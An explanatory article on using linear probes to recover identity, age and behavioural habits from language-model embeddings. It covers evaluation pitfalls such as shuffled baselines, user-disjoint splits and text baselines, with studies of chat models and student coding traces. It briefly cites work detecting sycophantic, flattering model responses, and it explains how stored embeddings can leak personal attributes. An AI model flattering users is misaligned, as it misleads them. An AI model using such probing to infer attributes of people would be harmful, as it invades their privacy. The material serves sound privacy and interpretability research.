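# Recovering information about individual users from language-model embeddings with linear probes

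## What embeddings, linear probes and user-specific information are

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model produces, or learns, to represent a text, an item or a person. Search tools, recommender systems and chat assistants use embeddings because computers can compare lists of numbers far more easily than texts. Suppose a messaging service deletes a user's messages at her request but keeps the embeddings it computed from them. Someone with the embeddings might still be able to learn who wrote the messages, roughly how old she is and whether she tends to write at length, even though nobody can read her words in the numbers. One way to test this is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that takes embeddings as input and predicts one chosen property. If the probe's predictions are also accurate for people whose data wasn't used to train it, the embeddings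 still contain information about that property after the messages are deleted.

Regulators have already dealt with a similar case, involving embeddings of faces rather than text. In January 2021 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, announced a proposed settlement with Everalbum, a company whose app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts but had kept them. The settlement required the company to delete those photos, as well as all face embeddings derived from photos of users who had not expressly consented to their use.

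A classifier may easily extract information from a text embedding that a person cannot interpret. Beková and Alves (2026) note in *Encoded but Exposed* that people often think of language embeddings as private, because they have hundreds of dimensions and humans cannot interpret them, and that companies frequently share them with outside service providers. The six text encoders they tested produce 384 or 768 numbers per text.

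### Three objects that researchers probe

A user vector is an embedding that represents one person, and a model can learn one directly. In *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) trained language models on records of students writing code on Pencil Code, a free educational site. They gave each student ID its own list of 768 numbers and placed that list at the start of every program the student wrote, as if it were an extra word. When the model mispredicts a student's next piece of code, training slightly adjusts both that student's list and the rest of the model. All students share the rest of the model, so a student's ID can affect predictions only through the list.

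*POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for people posting online. It assigned each author a private token, put that token in front of each of the author's posts, and trained a model to fill in hidden words. In 30% of cases the author's token was hidden as well, so the model also had to predict the author from the post.

A pooled embedding is a user vector that is computed from a person's history instead of learned, so it needs no user ID. An encoder turns each text or action into an embedding, and averaging those embeddings gives a single vector for the whole history. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) used simulated shopping histories with a median of 55 orders, embedding each product and taking the mean for each history. Anyone with the encoder and a history can compute a pooled embedding,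 even for a person who wasn't in the encoder's training data.

Chat models hold what they pick up about a user during a conversation in their hidden states, the numbers inside the model at one layer and one position while it processes a text. They usually have no separate component for this information. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) describes how hidden states are computed. The model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B has 24 layers and uses 2,880 numbers for each token.

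Researchers have to choose which of these states to read. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used LLaMa2Chat-13B, which has 5,120 numbers per position. They added "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message, as the start of a reply, and read the state at the final token. That state reflects what the model computes when prompted to guess the user's age, which may differ from what it computes while answering an ordinary question.

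### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term and compared probes to thermometers because they measure a network at many points without affecting it. The procedure has changed little since. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes taking a trained model, collecting its internal representations for examples with known labels, and training a separate classifier on those representations. The original model stays frozen because, if it could change too, a good score might only show that the model can learn the property.

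For a yes-or-no property the usual probe is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

h is the embedding, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training picks the w and b that give the correct labels high probability. When there are several categories, the researcher can fit one set of weights per category or, as Chen and colleagues did, train a separate yes-or-no probe for each (for example, "child" against every other age group).

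In a made-up example, an embedding has three numbers, h = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), and a probe for "under 25" has weights w = (1.5, 2.0, 0.5) and bias b = −0.3. Multiplying each number by its weight gives 1.2, −1.0 and 0.6, which sum to 0.8. Adding b gives 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the probe gives this user a 62% chance of being under 25. For a second user with h = (−0.4, −0.5, 0.2), the sum is −0.6 − 1.0 + 0.1 − 0.3 = −1.8, which σ converts to about 14%. The middle number is the same for both users, so it doesn't help distinguish them. A probe on a real hidden state does the same calculation with thousands of terms.

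For a quantity, researchers drop σ and use ridge regression. The prediction is ŷ = w · h + b, and training minimises

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

over the people in the training set. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with 768 weights and a couple of thousand people could otherwise fit a good deal of noise. With w = (0.10, −0.20, 0.05) and b = 0.12, the first user above gets 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.36, which might be a prediction that 36% of her edits undo earlier progress.

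Not every probe in this literature is linear. Ross and colleagues used ridge probes on their model's representations of code but small neural networks on the student vectors, so their student results show that the information can be recovered, but not that a weighted sum would recover it. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw probe score can't be interpreted without knowing how well simple features of the input already predict the same thing.

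### Four prediction targets

The claim that embeddings "contain user information" can mean different things, depending on what the probe predicts and what the researcher checks the prediction against.

Identity here means which person produced the data. The probe chooses among known candidates, and the ground truth is an account or authorship record. But an account may not belong to one person. Ross and colleagues noticed that a few Pencil Code IDs with more than 200 recorded programs belonged to whole classrooms sharing one login, so a probe that correctly picked out such an account would not have identified an individual.

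A behavioural tendency is a stable habit, such as how often someone undoes their own work. People don't usually record such habits themselves, so researchers compute the ground truth by averaging over many of a person's records. Ross and colleagues did this for 2,000 students, each with between 20 and 200 recorded programs. One of their measures was the share of edits that moved a program further from its final form. A reliable average needs many records, but Pencil Code users have a mean of only 2.86, so findings about habits in this dataset describe its unusually active users.

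User attributes are properties that many people share, such as age, gender or income group. Their labels should come from the person or from an official record. One of the datasets used by Kozaczuk and colleagues meets this standard. It contains the purchases of 5,027 US consumers who also reported in a survey whether they had recently moved house or become parents. Labelled chat logs are much harder to find. Chen and colleagues found no suitable set, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write conversations for invented users with an assigned age, gender, education and social class. The labels in that experiment are the attributes assigned in the prompt. A probe that recovers social class, for example, has learned to distinguish conversations written to sound like a poor user from those written to sound like a rich one, and real poor users may not sound like that.

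The model's belief about the user is different again. "Belief" here means what the hidden states indicate about the person, true or false, which Chen and colleagues call the chatbot's "user model". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained probes on conversations in which users stated their gender outright, then applied them to conversations that mentioned only an occupation. For the Chinese model Qwen3 14B, the probes' gender readings tended to lean more female in occupations with a larger real share of women (a rank correlation of 0.87). A man in a mostly female occupation will therefore tend to get a reading that leans female. That reading is wrong about his gender, but it may accurately measure what the model has inferred. Researchers have to check this through the model's behaviour, for instance by altering the hidden states and seeing whether its answers to him change, because records about the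 man can't show what the model inferred.

### Why prediction rewards information about the person

Language models are ordinarily trained to predict the next word of a text, not to identify its author. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a toy world to show why they learn information about authors anyway. In this world, an encyclopedia has three equally common types of author. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both. Each article lists ten propositions from a single author, with no label for the author's type.

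In a simple case, the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, and a model has processed four propositions from an article, all from the A set. A B-type could not have written them. An O-type could have, but chooses from a pool twice the size, so four A propositions in a row are only 1/16 as likely from an O-type as from an A-type. The odds are therefore 16 to 1 that the author is an A-type, and the next proposition has a 33/34 (97%) chance of also coming from the A set. A model that did not account for the author would assign this a probability of 50% and would have a higher average loss across articles.

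Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on 10,000 such articles. A linear model given the network's hidden state at the fifth token then recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles. Under the simplifying assumptions above, that is about the highest accuracy possible from five propositions, since an O-type will sometimes draw all five from one set by chance. A third of the authors share each type, so it is closer to an attribute than to an identity.

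Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, give the general argument. A language model computes its next prediction from its embedding of the sequence so far. If the predictions are perfect, the embedding must hold a summary s that is as good as the whole sequence for this purpose:

p(next | sequence) = p(next | s)

Now let the sequence come from one of several possible sources h, with each item independent once the source is fixed. The best prediction averages over the sources,

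p(next | sequence) = Σ p(next | h) × p(h | sequence)

and the only thing the model needs to carry forward is p(h | sequence), the probability of each source given what it has read. Put authors in place of sources and the embedding should hold a running estimate of who is writing. Real prose breaks the independence assumption, so this is a reason to expect author information and not a proof that it will be there.

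The same researchers ran an experiment relevant to the deleted messages. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current chat models) on sequences of random numbers drawn from distributions with different means and spreads. Linear probes recovered each distribution's summary statistics well. From the embedding at the tenth number, a probe recovered that number exactly but gave only a noisy estimate of the previous nine, so the model had mostly kept information about the distribution rather than the individual numbers.

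The same reasoning applies to predicting a shopper's next purchase or a student's next edit. But a model doesn't predict better by distinguishing two people who would write the same next words with the same probabilities, or by representing a trait that doesn't affect the data.

A model encodes a property if a reader can recover it from the numbers, and uses the property if it changes what the model does. Andreas's toy network showed both. The 98% figure is evidence of encoding, and the evidence of use is that the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time when Andreas set its starting state to the average state for A-type articles. In a review, Belinkov warns against assuming that a model uses a property because it encodes it.

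### Why researchers favour linear readers

A sufficiently powerful probe can compute much of the answer itself, which makes its success hard to interpret. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion. The file's raw bytes hold at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would let a person recognise the danger in time to run. Later layers of a network never add information about the input, but they can make it easier to extract, and a linear probe roughly measures that ease. Belinkov also cites evidence that nonlinear probes are more prone to memorising their training labels.

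The other reason is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in their activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and its appeal to older findings about word embeddings, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". If "older user" is a direction, a probe only has to measure how far an embedding lies along it.

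Arithmetic helps explain why a linear probe can recover information about a user from a pooled history. Kozaczuk and colleagues treat each shopper as a mixture of behaviour patterns. If 70% of a person's purchases fit a "dog lover" pattern and 30% fit a "new parent" pattern, the average of their purchase embeddings will be about 0.7 times the typical dog-lover embedding plus 0.3 times the typical new-parent embedding. A weighted sum of the average's coordinates can recover each proportion, provided the patterns' embeddings point in sufficiently different directions. In their simulation with 75 patterns, the best linear fit matched the true mixtures with a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 would be perfect) on averaged product embeddings. The similarity was 0.78 on embeddings from a trained transformer, where the arithmetic holds only approximately.

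A direction that can be used to read a property may not work for changing it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims that researchers don't keep separate. A probe's weights and a vector added to a hidden state are not interchangeable, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. If the first number in every embedding is multiplied by ten, the probe's first weight must be divided by ten to give the same reading, while the first entry of the added vector must be multiplied by ten to have the same effect.

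The strongest version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A linear probe can also fail because of the label the researcher chose. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Similarly, if a linear probe fails to find a user's age, the model may represent life stage instead. Anyone trying to learn something from the embeddings of deleted messages can try other labels or a more powerful extraction method.

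## What a probe's score does and does not show

Suppose a linear probe on chat users' embeddings predicts with 94% accuracy whether a user is under 25. That could be strong evidence that the probe can infer age, or no evidence at all. If 94% of the users are 25 or older, always answering "25 or older" would be just as accurate without using the embeddings. The researcher may have tested the probe on the same users it was trained on. Or the users may have mentioned their ages, which a simple word search would also have found.

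### Perfect scores on random labels

Accuracy on the training data is the least informative number, because a probe with enough weights can fit any labels. Take 500 users, each with an embedding of 768 numbers, and toss a coin to give each user a label of +1 or −1. To separate the two groups perfectly, it is enough to find weights w and a bias b such that

w · hᵢ + b = tᵢ for i = 1, …, 500

where hᵢ is user i's embedding and tᵢ is that user's label. This is a system of 500 linear equations with 769 unknowns (768 weights and the bias). It has a solution for every possible set of labels as long as the embeddings are in general position, which here means that no embedding equals a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights. The probe then gets all 500 coin tosses right.

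The same argument covers n points in d dimensions when n is at most d + 1. In two dimensions, a straight line can separate two labels on three points for all eight ways of assigning them, unless the points lie on one line. With four points, some assignments can't be separated, such as when the points are the corners of a square and each diagonal pair has a different label from the other pair.

*Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) notes that points drawn from a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction are in general position with probability one. Real embeddings can violate this condition. For example, two users with identical histories will have identical pooled embeddings, so no rule based on these embeddings can give them different labels.

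A linear probe can often fit random labels perfectly even with more than d + 1 users, where d is the number of dimensions in the embedding. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) describes Thomas Cover's 1965 result that a linear rule without a bias can produce half of all labellings when there are twice as many points as dimensions. A bias acts as one extra dimension, so for a 768-dimensional embedding the halfway point is 1,538 users. By the same formula, a probe can fit nearly every labelling of 1,000 users and almost none of 2,000. But even with 2,000 users, a regression without a penalty on its weights would account for about 38% of the variance in a column of random numbers (768/1,999).

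Chen and colleagues' probes take as input a hidden state of 5,120 numbers for each conversation, and Garg counts 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute in their data. With more numbers than conversations, a linear probe could fit almost any labels, so its training accuracy would not show whether the hidden states contain information about age or gender.

### Shuffled baselines and control tasks

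A probe can memorise its training data, so it should be scored on held-out people, whose data was not used to train it. A probe that has memorised 500 coin tosses will get only about half of the next 100 right. A held-out score can still be high by luck. With 100 held-out users and two equally common labels, guessing scores 58% or more about 7% of the time. If a researcher tests all 24 layers of a model and reports the best score, the chance of reaching 58% by luck would be 81% if the layers gave independent results. It is somewhat lower in practice because neighbouring layers are similar.

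A shuffled baseline measures how well a probe can score by chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels among people, trains and tests the probe the same way as before, including choosing the best layer, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The real score should be higher than nearly all of the shuffled scores.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a widely used text encoder. A simple probe predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive, even when BERT had entirely random weights instead of trained ones.

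A network with random weights has learned nothing about sentiment, but it still turns different words into different numbers, and that can be enough for a probe to learn which words go with good reviews. Comparing the probe's score with a baseline trained on shuffled labels wouldn't reveal this, because the connection between words and labels is real. To find out whether the model's training contributed anything, a researcher has to probe the same network with random weights and compare the scores.

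Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the related problem that a powerful probe can score well by memorising. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary one random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

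| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network is much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and its accuracy on the real task fell by only 0.1 points.

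Researchers can design a control to test for a specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and label but broke any other link between states and labels. Probes trained on the real labels still did better. For user data, a researcher could shuffle age labels only among people who write about the same topic, to test whether the embeddings give a probe any information about age beyond what it could infer from topic.

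### Splitting by person, session and topic

Most user datasets hold many records per person, and how the researcher divides them between training and test sets can affect a probe's score. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten recordings. If the recordings are split randomly between the training and test sets, a classifier will be right every time, because it has already seen that the person who walks at 0.4 is healthy. It would be close to useless on a fifth person, because walking speed barely separates the two groups.

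Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, measured the effect on real voice recordings from 22 men, half of whom had Parkinson's. They shuffled the diagnoses between men, so that each man had a single, possibly false, diagnosis across all his recordings, and then split the recordings at random into training and test sets. Shuffling removed the disease signal, so the AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) should have been about 0.5, but the shuffled runs centred on 0.95. The AUC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled scores, so the classifier was mostly recognising the men.

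This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with people in place of words. The baseline depends on whether the diagnoses are shuffled by person or by recording. If Chaibub Neto and colleagues had shuffled them separately for every recording, each man would have had mixed labels, the baseline would have dropped to about 0.5, and 0.95 would have looked like an excellent result.

A probe for an attribute such as age or income needs a user-disjoint split, in which nobody appears in both the training and the test data. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) uses such a split for posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where the labels include gender and country. Without one, accuracy can be inflated by an amount that varies between datasets. Saeb and colleagues classified physical activities from phone sensors and found an error of 2% when the training and test data shared people,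 against 7% to 27% when the test data contained only new people, depending on how many people were in the data. *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist* reports that accuracy on sleep recordings from 20 people dropped from 0.891 to 0.827 with a user-disjoint split. The gap tends to shrink as the number of people grows, because individuals become harder to tell apart.

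Learned user vectors slightly complicate testing on new people. A model learns these vectors only for people in its training data, so a test person can be new to the probe but not to the model. That is enough for testing whether a probe can recover an attribute, provided the model's training data did not include the attribute labels.

A user-disjoint split cannot work for an identity probe, which chooses among known people and needs examples of each. The researcher has to hold out occasions instead. *Learning Cardiac Features* (2026) warns that when researchers identify people by their heartbeats within one session, they may partly be detecting the placement of the electrodes or the person's posture that day. In *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026), accuracy on behavioural data was 95.03% when the training data included part of the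 second session, and 86.41% when the system trained only on the first session and was tested on the second.

With text, the main confound is topic, since each person tends to write about the same things. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text encoder to tell apart 203 authors of machine-learning papers, and attributed each new abstract to the author whose known abstracts had the closest embeddings. This is a nearest-neighbour method, not a linear probe, but topic confounds both. The attribution was correct for 53.2% of abstracts, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Popp and colleagues then had a language model write a neutral abstract for each paper from an outline, with no information about the author's style. The attribution was still correct for 31.0% of these abstracts.

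Much of what looks like recognition of an author's style could therefore come from the subject matter. The remaining 22 points aren't a clean measure of style either because, as Popp and colleagues point out, rewriting an abstract can change more than its style. Testing on new topics helps only if they don't overlap with the training topics. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) argues that datasets often treat overlapping topics as separate, so a "cross-topic" test can reward recognition of familiar subjects.

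A probe's reliance on topic isn't always a flaw, though. Someone trying to link two anonymous accounts can use the fact that both post about beekeeping. The train/test split should rule out topic if the claim is about a person's style, but not if it is about linking that person's data by any means available.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even a probe that predicts well for people outside its training data may only be using information already available in the text. A text baseline checks for this by training a classifier on the input text alone, without the language model. The classifier usually uses TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases and gives more weight to rarer ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of model-internal information only if it beats both such a classifier and always guessing the most common label.

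Word counts alone can score almost as high as a probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used probes to detect responses that flatter or give in to the user. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, word counts reached AUCs of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, and the probes did only 0.01 to 0.03 better. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports a wider gap for probes that sort questions into six levels of cognitive difficulty. Guessing gives an accuracy of 16.7%, word counts 73% and the probes 90%. This is better evidence that the model adds information beyond the words themselves, but word counts ignore most word order, and a stronger text classifier might close part of the gap.

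Garg turned these comparisons into a scale. The floor is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the property. The ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. The distance between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom it recovers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In a hypothetical example, a probe predicts users' age group with an accuracy of 0.94. A word-count classifier reaches 0.93, and the best possible reader of the same conversations would reach 0.98. Then U = (0.94 − 0.93) / (0.98 − 0.93) = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, so the probe achieves a fifth of the possible improvement over the word-count classifier.

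With so little headroom, small changes in the probe's accuracy or the floor also change U a lot. If the test set has 500 users, the standard error of the probe's accuracy is about 0.01, as large as its advantage over the floor. Lowering the floor from 0.93 to 0.91 would raise U to 0.43. The ceiling is also often unknown. Garg mostly set it to 1 for published language-model probes, which can make a positive U too low but never too high. Here it would give a U of 0.14.

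A large gap between two raw scores can mostly disappear on this scale. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a property that partly depends on how thoroughly the cells were sequenced. The probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But sequencing depth alone explained 0.60 of the variance on the first and only 0.13 on the second. The model recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

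Headroom can disappear because the floor rises to the ceiling, as when users state their age and any word counter can find it, or because the ceiling falls to the floor, as when conversations are too short to reveal age to anybody. Garg produced mostly the second effect in small transformers that had to combine the results of several studies. When the data became noisier, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and U rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The drop in R² was therefore not evidence that the model's representation had got worse. Likewise, if a probe for age does worse on short chats than on long ones, the reason may be a difference between the chats rather than in how the model represents age.

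### Recoverable is not the same as computed

There is a hard upper limit on what an embedding can reveal. Once a model is fixed, the embedding is a function of its input, so any probe on the embedding is also a rule for the text: run the model, then apply the probe. The best possible reader of the text can always follow that rule and so can't do worse. In information theory this is the data-processing inequality,

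I(T; embedding) ≤ I(T; input)

where T is the property and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An embedding holds no more information about a person than the data that went into it. For a learned user vector, that data includes all the records the model trained on.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) concludes that if a model gives every sentence its own distinct set of embeddings, those embeddings hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The model can change only how easy that information is to extract. Suppose a user mentions revising for "Year 11 mocks", which are practice exams that English pupils sit at 15 or 16. The phrase may never appear in a word counter's training data from 2,000 people, but a language model may have been trained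 on thousands of examples of it and place it near other talk of school, where a linear probe can pick it up.

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to selectivity and saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising. They recommended the most accurate probe available because it gives the best estimate of the information present. Hewitt and Liang wanted to learn how the model arranges its information, and a probe that learns much of the task itself is poorly suited to that. The disagreement largely goes away once a researcher says whether the probe is meant to show that information is present or how the model arranges it.

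If a probe predicts a user's attribute no better than a baseline that uses only the text, its score doesn't show that the model itself infers the attribute from indirect evidence. Garg found that wording alone predicted the attributes in Chen and colleagues' conversations about as well as their probes did, so those accuracies don't establish that the chatbot had inferred them. Even a score well above the baseline doesn't show that the model uses the attribute. Testing that requires experiments that alter the hidden states.

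The second is a claim about recoverability, that someone who has only the embeddings can learn the property. The probe should then be compared with what that person could guess without the embeddings, not with the text baseline. Suppose that 60% of the users of the messaging service with embeddings of deleted messages are 25 or older, and that word counts and a probe each predict the age group with 93% accuracy. The probe provides no evidence that the encoder inferred anybody's age. But whoever obtains the embeddings can't count words in the deleted messages. Without the embeddings, that person would be right 60% of the time by always guessing "25 or older". With the embeddings and labelled examples for training a probe, they would be right 93% of the time. The random-weight BERT is the extreme case, because a network that has learned nothing can still pass on information about its input.

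Neither claim carries over to real users if the probe relied on a cue that exists only in synthetic data, which is the risk with Chen and colleagues' invented users. If a language model told to play a teenager starts every message with "OMG", user-disjoint splits and shuffled baselines will not reveal the problem, because "OMG" does predict the label in that dataset. Finding out whether real users' embeddings reveal their ages requires a test on people whose ages are known.

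### Why a failed linear probe does not show absence

A low score is even harder to interpret than a high one. In the square from earlier, suppose embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to group A, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) belong to group B. To separate the groups, a linear probe would need w · h + b to be positive for both A points and negative for both B points. Adding the two A conditions cancels the weights and leaves 2b > 0, while adding the two B conditions leaves 2b < 0. No linear probe can satisfy both, even though the product of the two numbers in each embedding always identifies the group.

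Trained networks can hold information that a linear probe partly misses. On the Othello network, Garg's linear probe scored 0.745 at classifying squares as black, white or empty, while a nonlinear probe scored 0.89 with the same labels. Labelling pieces as "black" or as "my piece" also makes a large difference to how well linear probes do on this network.

More generally, a probe gives a lower limit on the information in an embedding. Pimentel and colleagues write this as

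I(T; embedding) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | embedding)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone reads the embedding, and H_q is the probe's average error, measured on the same scale. A worse probe has a larger error and so gives a lower limit, but the amount of information in the embedding stays the same. Their results show how loose the limit can be. BERT's embedding of a word in a sentence should contain at least as much information about its part of speech as a fixed embedding of the word alone. In six of eleven languages, however, their estimates were slightly lower for BERT, even though they had trained 50 neural probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning from limited data.

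A probe may fail because the researcher had data from too few people, penalised the weights too heavily or read the wrong layer. A company that tries one linear probe on its stored embeddings and finds nothing has shown only that this probe failed. The data-processing inequality can sometimes rule out every probe. For example, if people's messages have no statistical connection with their blood type, no probe can recover blood type from embeddings of those messages.

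## Evidence from models trained on records of what people do

Each time a student runs a program on Pencil Code, the site's server receives the current version of the code. Ross and colleagues used nine years of these requests to assemble 3.8 million traces from 1.3 million usernames. A trace contains, in order, the timestamped versions of a program that one student ran under one title, such as "snowman". It includes mistakes, deletions and changes of plan that don't appear in the finished program, so it should contain more evidence of the student's habits.

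### What edits add to finished programs

Ross and colleagues mainly used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and added a vector for each student. They trained separate copies on full traces, on final programs only, and on synthetic traces, which build up a real final program by adding lines, with no deletions or corrections. If student vectors learned from full traces predict habits better than those learned from final programs, the edits probably contain something about the student that the finished work doesn't. Full traces also contain more text, so they trained further copies on fewer traces to match the amount of text in the final programs.

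The models first wrote new programs, given a student ID and a title. The table shows results for a larger model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The scores are BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a generated program shares with the real one (1 is a perfect match). In the first column of scores, the student and the title had both appeared in training, but never together.

| Training data | Known student, known title | New student, known title | Known student, new title |
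|---|---|---|---|
| Final programs | 0.262 | 0.246 | 0.042 |
| Traces, same amount of text | 0.284 | 0.276 | 0.059 |

The score of the model trained on traces was 0.008 lower with new students, less than the standard error of 0.013, and 0.225 lower with new titles. What a student's finished snowman looks like depends mostly on the title rather than the student.

How students work could still be more personal than what they produce. Backtracking is measured as the share of edits that move a program further from its final version, based on edit distance (the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another). If the five versions in a trace are at distances 40, 25, 31, 12 and 0 from the final one, one of the four edits (from 25 to 31) is backtracking, a ratio of 25%. Backtracking in the model's generated traces correlated with backtracking in the real ones. The correlation was slightly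 lower for students the model had never seen, so the student ID contributed something, but the title probably accounted for much of the correlation.

### Predicting what a student will do next

Ross and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the model's hidden states predict a student's later behaviour. They took 100 assignments, sampled 50 traces of each, and made a partial trace ending at each version the student had run. For each partial trace, they averaged the model's last-layer hidden states. They then trained ridge probes on these averages to predict targets that included whether the student would backtrack later, how many more attempts and seconds the student would take, and whether the final program would run. For these targets, they left out partial traces that already included the final program, because a probe could otherwise have predicted "no more attempts" by detecting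 that the program was finished.

Every probe beat its shuffled baseline. To find out how much the student ID contributed, the researchers also ran the partial traces through the model with shuffled IDs. Most probes did significantly worse, except the one predicting whether the final program would run. This is decent evidence that the hidden states combine the code so far with information about the particular student.

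However, the gap doesn't measure how much the right ID helps, because a wrong ID supplies misleading information. The model may do worse with another student's vector than with no information about the student. An average of all the student vectors would have been a more informative comparison.

The data split could also have raised the scores. One trace supplies many partial traces that differ by a single edit, and the researchers describe their train/test splits as random. If partial traces from the same trace were in both the training and test sets, the probes could partly have been recognising traces, much as the Parkinson's classifiers recognised men. Shuffling the IDs might make these partial traces harder to match, which would account for part of the gap between real and shuffled IDs.

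### What the student vectors contain

The other probing experiment used only the student vectors, without code. For 2,000 students, the probes had to predict each student's average on measures such as backtracking, time spent and number of comments. The probes were small neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, not linear probes.

The probes beat the shuffled baselines on vectors from both the full-trace model and the final-program model. They did significantly better with the full-trace vectors on every measure except the year the student was active, even on things visible in finished programs, such as how often a student uses the command "await". Some of that advantage could come from the larger amount of training text, because this comparison used the full-size trace model and not the copy trained on a matched amount.

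The result is limited evidence of stable habits, because Ross and colleagues averaged over all of a student's traces, and the model had trained on most of those traces. The probes therefore show that a vector summarises what a student did. A test on later programs is needed to show whether it also predicts what the student will do.

A student's average also depends on which assignments the student chose. Suppose that every student backtracks on 20% of edits when drawing pictures and on 40% when writing games. A student with eight drawings and two games will average 24%, and one with two drawings and eight games will average 36%. A probe will predict both averages correctly if it can detect a preference for games in the vectors, even though the two students backtrack at the same rate on each type of assignment. The comparison with the final-program model is weak evidence against this explanation,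 since that model's vectors can also reflect the choice of assignments, and they predicted backtracking less well. Subtracting each assignment's usual rate before averaging would address the problem more directly.

The year in which a student was active can also look like a habit. Given a known student's ID, the models generated timestamps from the right year, so if the assignments or the editor changed between 2015 and 2024, the year alone would predict some of the student's behaviour. Shared logins are a separate problem because the average for a shared ID would describe a group. The upper limit of 200 traces per ID excluded the busiest classroom accounts, but less active ones would have stayed in.

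Even the backtracking measure is ambiguous, because it treats the last program in a trace as the student's goal from the start. When a program was titled "first", users often seemed to start with the site's default example and then switch to something else, which can count as backtracking. *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* points out that the study also leaves out the learning environment's responses to students, so a student can leave the same trace whether they delete ten lines because of an error message or on a whim.

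### New students and a borrowed vector

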